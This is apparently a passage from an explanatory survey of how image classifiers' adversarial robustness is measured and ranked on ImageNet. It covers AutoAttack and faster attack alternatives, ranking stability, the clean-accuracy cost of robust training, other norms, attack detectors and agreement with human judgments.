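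Scionis and colleagues ranked the ten ImageNet networks with AutoAttack at different budgets, and every network moved by at least two places. Under l-infinity attacks, they found just one pair of networks whose order changed only above the standard budget, which suggests that much of the movement happens at smaller budgets.

The curve score, which is meant to rank models without the need to choose a budget, gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the imaginary best model fails on its last image. That range can include changes large enough to alter what a photograph shows. For someone concerned with changes of up to 4/255, accuracy at 4/255 is more relevant than the curve score.

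The largest ensemble uses two to four times as many passes as AutoAttack at 4/255, but it covers every budget, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each. The smallest ensemble uses fewer passes than AutoAttack on six of the ten networks and also puts all ten in the same order at 4/255.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak models early. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's after 12,000, it will still be below it after the full test. A different attack could reverse that order if it lowered the older model's curve far enough. The ensembles contain no black-box attack, so Scionis and colleagues warn against relying on them to evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

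### Faster alternatives to AutoAttack

Adaptive Auto Attack, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues, saves computation in two ways. Before each run, it takes a few steps that push the class scores in a chosen direction. The first run uses random directions, and later runs favour the kinds that led to successful attacks on the same model. It also gradually stops attacking the images with the lowest loss, where it is least likely to succeed. By the later runs, it has dropped about 90% or more of the images.

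Its average saving of about ten times comes mainly from CIFAR models. On ImageNet, the saving for robust networks is closer to five times:

| ImageNet network, 5,000 images, 4/255 | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | AutoAttack passes | Adaptive Auto Attack passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 38.12% | 19.0 million | 4.0 million |
| ResNet-50 | 34.66% | 34.64% | 17.3 million | 3.7 million |
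| ResNet-18 | 25.30% | 25.16% | 12.7 million | 2.9 million |

The new attack fooled the first two networks on one more image each than AutoAttack did, and the third on seven more. These improvements are tiny, but the attack is still useful because it needs only a fifth of the computation.

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an even faster test. For each target class t, the attack raises z_t − z_y, the target's score minus the correct class's score, without rescaling it, and uses APGD's rule for shortening steps. The fastest version targets only the three highest-scoring wrong classes and stops as soon as one attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, this version took about 3% of AutoAttack's time.

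Gao and colleagues' results also bear on whether AutoAttack misses much by trying only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, targeting the top three wrong classes was 99.49% as successful as targeting all 99, and targeting the top five was 99.82% as successful. That is encouraging, but ImageNet has ten times as many classes, and their main experiments don't include the full dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, they compared only loss functions. A 20-step attack had a success rate of 82.97% with their loss function and 78.78% with cross-entropy.

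The fast version can rank models in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and another on examples made with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is also a difference between class scores.

| Test | Trained on PGD examples | Trained on Carlini–Wagner examples |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with targeted attacks | 46.12% | 45.26% |
| Minimum-margin, three targets, 20 steps | 46.69% | 46.77% |
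| Minimum-margin, nine targets, 100 steps | 46.12% | 45.22% |

The three-target attack overstated the second network's robustness by 1.5 points and the first's by 0.6, which reversed their order. The second network may have learned to resist this kind of attack in particular, since the two losses are similar. The slower version of the attack ranked the networks in the same order as AutoAttack.

Scionis and colleagues describe the later AutoAE as a greedy method for dividing iterations among attacks at a single budget. AutoAttack was still the standard test in 2026, and some researchers save computation by running a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs three attacks and reports scores about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This difference is four times the gap between the top two ImageNet models, so the paper's scores can be compared with each other but not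 with the leaderboard's.

### How often do scores and ranks change?

The published figures allow a rough count. The last column counts pairs of models that swap places, leaving out ties.

| Change of test | Models | Scores that fell | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD to AutoAttack, ImageNet | 21 | 21 | 5 of 210 |
| AutoAttack to Adaptive Auto Attack, ImageNet | 3 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AutoAttack to Adaptive Auto Attack, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 35 | 1 of 595 |
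| AutoAttack to the 12,000-pass ensemble, ImageNet | 10 | 1 | 0 of 45 |
| Accuracy at 4/255 to curve score, ImageNet | 10 | – | 4 of 45 |

Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers every score by a point or more and reverses the order of about one pair of models in 40. General-purpose attacks stronger than AutoAttack usually lower a score by only about a tenth of a point more, and they very rarely reverse a pair. The one CIFAR-10 pair that changed order had been only 0.02 points apart. Ranking models by the whole curve across budgets instead of at one budget reverses about one pair in 11, so the choice of budget affects the order more than the choice among strong attacks.

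These counts are less reassuring for the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, where only six images separate MIMIR Swin-L from ARES Swin-L. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered ResNet-18's score by seven images. The ImageNet tests of Adaptive Auto Attack and the minimum-norm ensembles included neither Swin-L model, nor any defence like MeanSparse. For models with unusual components like MeanSparse, an attack designed for the defence is much more likely to change the ranking than a faster or larger general-purpose attack.

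## What does a high rank leave out?

Even if every attack worked perfectly, a RobustBench rank would reflect only how accurately a model classifies images whose pixels have been changed by up to 4/255. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in accuracy on unaltered photographs or under another kind of attack.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model achieves, so a reader can't tell how much accuracy the robustness cost. In July 2026, Bunzel compared RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models with several kinds of ordinary model:

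| Ordinary model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 91.00% | 17.88 points |
| Median of 105 published models | 82.60% | 9.48 points |
| Same architecture, trained normally | 83.12% (median) | 8.52 points |

The last row gives the best estimate of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because the gap to the best model also reflects differences in design, size and training data. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 64.02% clean accuracy, is 27 points behind the best model, but an ordinary ResNet-50 is already 14.5 points behind it. The two versions of the ResNet-50 differ by only 12.5 points.

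Bunzel tried to remove the effect of training data by also finding the highest accuracy among models that used no extra data. That figure is 91.00% too, which is almost certainly wrong, because it belongs to CoCa, which learned from captioned images, and ImageNet has no captions. Bunzel took the "extra data" labels from Papers with Code, a public collection of results, and warns that they may be unreliable.

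The same-architecture comparison has weaknesses too. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from a model library and from the papers that introduced each architecture, so training recipes and image preparation may differ. Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet pairs as exact matches, although several of the robust models have a modified first layer. One robust model scores 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, which may be due more to a poor match between the two models than to robust training.

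Bunzel also misidentifies the model that comes closest to ordinary accuracy, naming ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, at 1.02 points below the median ordinary model without extra data. That gap would require a clean accuracy of 81.48%, which is the figure for MixedNUTS. The ConvNeXt-B model has a clean accuracy of 75.90%.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models from 2020 averaged 60.25% clean accuracy, 30 points below the best ordinary model of that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, a gap of less than 14 points. The billion-parameter ViT-g of Wang and colleagues reaches 83.9%, slightly above the median ordinary model, though it was trained on far more data than most ordinary models.

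Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the images, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Then

accuracy of the ordinary model = (1 − q) · c_ordinary

accuracy of the robust model = (1 − q) · c_robust + q · r

where c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy. The two are equal when

q = (c_ordinary − c_robust) / (c_ordinary − c_robust + r)

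The ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52%, while the robust one has a clean accuracy of 64.02% and a robust accuracy of 34.96%. With these figures, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall if less than 26% of images are attacked. With Bunzel's average gap of 8.52 points in clean accuracy and average robust accuracy of 46.69%, the threshold is 15%. Even when attacks are rarer than that, the robust model may still be the better choice if mistakes on attacked images do more harm, as they might in a filter for banned content.

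### Other norms

Attackers can also work within an l2 budget, which limits straight-line distance, or an l1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 2 and an l1 budget of 75 on models trained only against l-infinity attacks. This l1 budget lets an attacker change 75 of the image's 150,528 values from 0 to 1, or change all of them by about an eighth of a brightness level.

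| Model | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| ARES ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 44.68% | 21.23% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
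| ARES Swin-B | 56.16% | 47.86% | 23.91% |

The columns use different kinds of budget, so a model's l1 score is not comparable with its l-infinity score. The order within each column matters instead, and it changes a good deal from one column to another. ViT-B ranks last of the four base-sized models under l-infinity attacks, by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but first under the other two attacks, by at least seven points.

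The table also shows that the tie between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 is specific to l-infinity attacks. The two networks are one point apart under those attacks, but the transformer, DeiT-S, is 23 points ahead under l2 attacks and 18 points ahead under l1 attacks.

Changes that improve a model's rank can raise or lower its accuracy against l2 and l1 attacks, which the l-infinity leaderboard score doesn't measure. Adding a convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T raised its l-infinity accuracy by less than a point but its l2 and l1 accuracy by about ten points each. Singh and colleagues call the reason an open question. Heavy augmentation improved the l-infinity accuracy of ConvNeXt-T without the stem but lowered its l2 accuracy by 4.3 points and its l1 accuracy by 4.0.

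*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested l1 attacks with the usual budget and an added cap on the change to each value. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, an l1 version of APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without the cap and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255, so large changes to a few pixels were mostly unnecessary.

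That can't be the whole explanation for networks trained against l-infinity attacks, because these small changes lie inside the l-infinity ball used in their training. ConvNeXt-T classifies 48.6% of images correctly under l-infinity attacks and 14.9% under l1 attacks. So for at least a third of the images, the l1 attack either changed some value by more than 4/255 or found an example that the l-infinity attacks had missed. Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained models varied more in how much the cap weakened an attack.

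### Unseen attacks and new photographs

Real attackers don't have to keep to any of these norms. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks against six attacks not used in their training. One was an l1 attack, and the others warped the image, altered its compressed JPEG form, or added fog, snow or a textured pattern designed to fool the network.

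For each attack, a network's score is its total accuracy at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best that adversarial training against that attack had achieved. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The next table gives results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes against l-infinity attacks of different sizes.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
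|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 helped against both l-infinity and unseen attacks. Increasing the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the l-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the average score against unseen attacks by almost five. The best l2-trained network scored 50.7 against the unseen attacks, higher than any l-infinity-trained network. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of this benchmark with eighteen new attacks.

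*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger comparison, is more favourable to the ranking. It tested 706 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, first with their usual attack on new or degraded images, such as blurred or foggy photographs, and then with six unfamiliar attacks on the usual test images. For ImageNet models trained against l-infinity attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first test and 22 in the second, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same.

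The link is weaker for unfamiliar attacks that are not bounded by a norm, such as shifts in colour. Among l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models, each extra ten points of standard robust accuracy went with about 6.4 more points on new collections of photographs, but only 3.7 more under these attacks. Standard robust accuracy explained 99% of the variation between models on the new photographs and 62% under the unfamiliar attacks. One CIFAR-10 model resisted unfamiliar attacks unusually well, so it rose from 70th place to third when Li and colleagues ranked the models by their combined results on the new tests.

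Robustness to attacks is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that stayed accurate under artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often did little or no better on photographs from new sources. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied datasets.

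More data and larger networks may also help against attacks in other norms. ViT-g was trained only against l-infinity attacks, but according to the model page of Wang and colleagues, its accuracy is 70.4% under l2 attacks and 46.7% under l1 attacks, with the budgets that Singh and colleagues used. These figures are about 14 and 13 points above the previous best for l-infinity-trained models. ViT-g's accuracy is still 24 points lower under l1 attacks than under l-infinity attacks, and a user could not have predicted the size of that gap from its l-infinity score of 71.0%.

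### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

Another objection is that the standard test is unrealistically hard. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a simple detector could catch nearly all of AutoAttack's adversarial examples. *Beyond Accuracy* later cited this criticism as one reason for not using AutoAttack as its main test.

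The detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Adversarial changes tend to leave a recognisable trace in the strengths of these waves. Lorenz and colleagues trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), to detect it. One version used only the input image, and another used the signals inside the attacked network.

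They attacked ordinary WideResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of faces, and ImageNet images shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels a side. They then counted how often an attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector:

share of successful attacks with a detector = share that fool the network × share that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the random forest detector identified every adversarial example from the input alone. The detector did no better than chance on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and missed 53% of its examples.

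The case is weaker at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. The table shows how often AutoAttack succeeded against ImageNet networks with a random-forest detector in place.

| Image size | Input only, 8/255 | Input only, 4/255 | Input only, 2/255 | Network signals, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 11.0% | 27.3% | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| 64 × 64 | 4.3% | 19.3% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 128 × 128 | 0.7% | 17.0% | 41.0% | 0.3% |

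The input-only detector also raises many false alarms at 4/255. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If their tests used equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, as seems likely from the scores, this detector flagged 40% to 50% of the unaltered ImageNet images. The version that examines the network's signals flagged only about 2% to 7%, so it is stronger evidence for their argument.

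The comparison with DeepFool depends partly on AutoAttack's budget. AutoAttack keeps its changes within a limit but doesn't minimize them. A tiny change is enough to fool an ordinary network, so most of an 8/255 budget is unnecessary and makes the attack easier to detect. With a budget of 0.5/255 on 64-pixel ImageNet images, AutoAttack fooled the network and escaped the input-only detector on 54.4% of images, compared with 48.3% for DeepFool. Against the other detector, DeepFool still did much better, with 52.7% to AutoAttack's 24.3%. Lorenz and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, which generally take larger changes to fool.

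The main reply is that none of these attacks was trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image x′ that maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss, D is the detector's estimate that someone has altered the image, and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The random forest blocks gradients, but the attacker could use a substitute gradient or a search that needs none. Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences that reject suspicious images, including one on ImageNet, by designing attacks for them.

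Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who adapt by altering the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers that learned from earlier ones. Attackers could also adapt to a detector, so it needs its own adaptive test, which Lorenz and colleagues did not run. Their results show that AutoAttack's examples are easy to recognise, but not that a network with this detector would be safe. The detector might still stop attackers who don't know it is there.

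Lorenz and colleagues also argued that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones, because detection improved with image size. Their ImageNet figures show this improvement at 8/255 and 4/255, but no clear trend between 64 and 128 pixels at 2/255. The concern applies more to RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking than to its ImageNet ranking, which uses images of at least 224 × 224 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues did not test images that large.

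### Do robust models see what people see?

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models sort images more like people do, using images on which robust models disagree. This is a natural expectation because adversarial changes fool networks but not people.

They used four ARES models: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair, they chose two categories, A and B, and searched for an image that the first model confidently labelled A and the second confidently labelled B. The search minimised

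−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f and g are the two models' probabilities for image x. The total is close to zero only when both models are nearly certain of their different answers.

Changing pixels freely tends to produce images that people can't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead searched over the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Their search method needed only the models' outputs, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. They used eight categories, including lion, golden retriever and race car, which gave 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of models and three images for each combination, they generated 1,008 images.

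Sixty participants each judged 168 of the images, so ten people saw each one. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each image was made so that two of the four models disagreed about it. The models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' average had to be about 50%, because whenever a person sided with one model, the other was wrong. People could still have consistently sided with one particular model, but they didn't, even on images where all ten people agreed.

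The results for 17 other RobustBench models are more informative, because Reznik and colleagues had not used these models to make the images. The models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point difference is 11.9 to 16.0 points. The best of the 17 models reached 73.2% agreement.

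This does not contradict the models' robustness scores. Robust accuracy depends only on what a model does within 4/255 of the test photographs, and the generated images were under no such limit. Suppose a photograph of a lion gradually blends into one of a golden retriever, and the pixel value that changes most changes by 200 brightness levels. The blend is within 4/255 of the lion photograph only for the first 2% of the way, and within 4/255 of the retriever photograph only for the last 2%. A model could be perfectly robust on both photographs and switch from "lion" to "retriever" anywhere in between, including at a point where every person still sees a lion.

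Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between agreement with people and either clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.5 would not have been significant, so a weaker link is possible. The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with small images in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

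A model can also be too insensitive to large changes in an image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes altered images in which the object dissolves into coloured noise while the model keeps the original label with almost complete confidence. Some of the changes were as large as the image content itself. A robustness test at 4/255 cannot reveal this failure because it only checks whether small changes make the label wrong.
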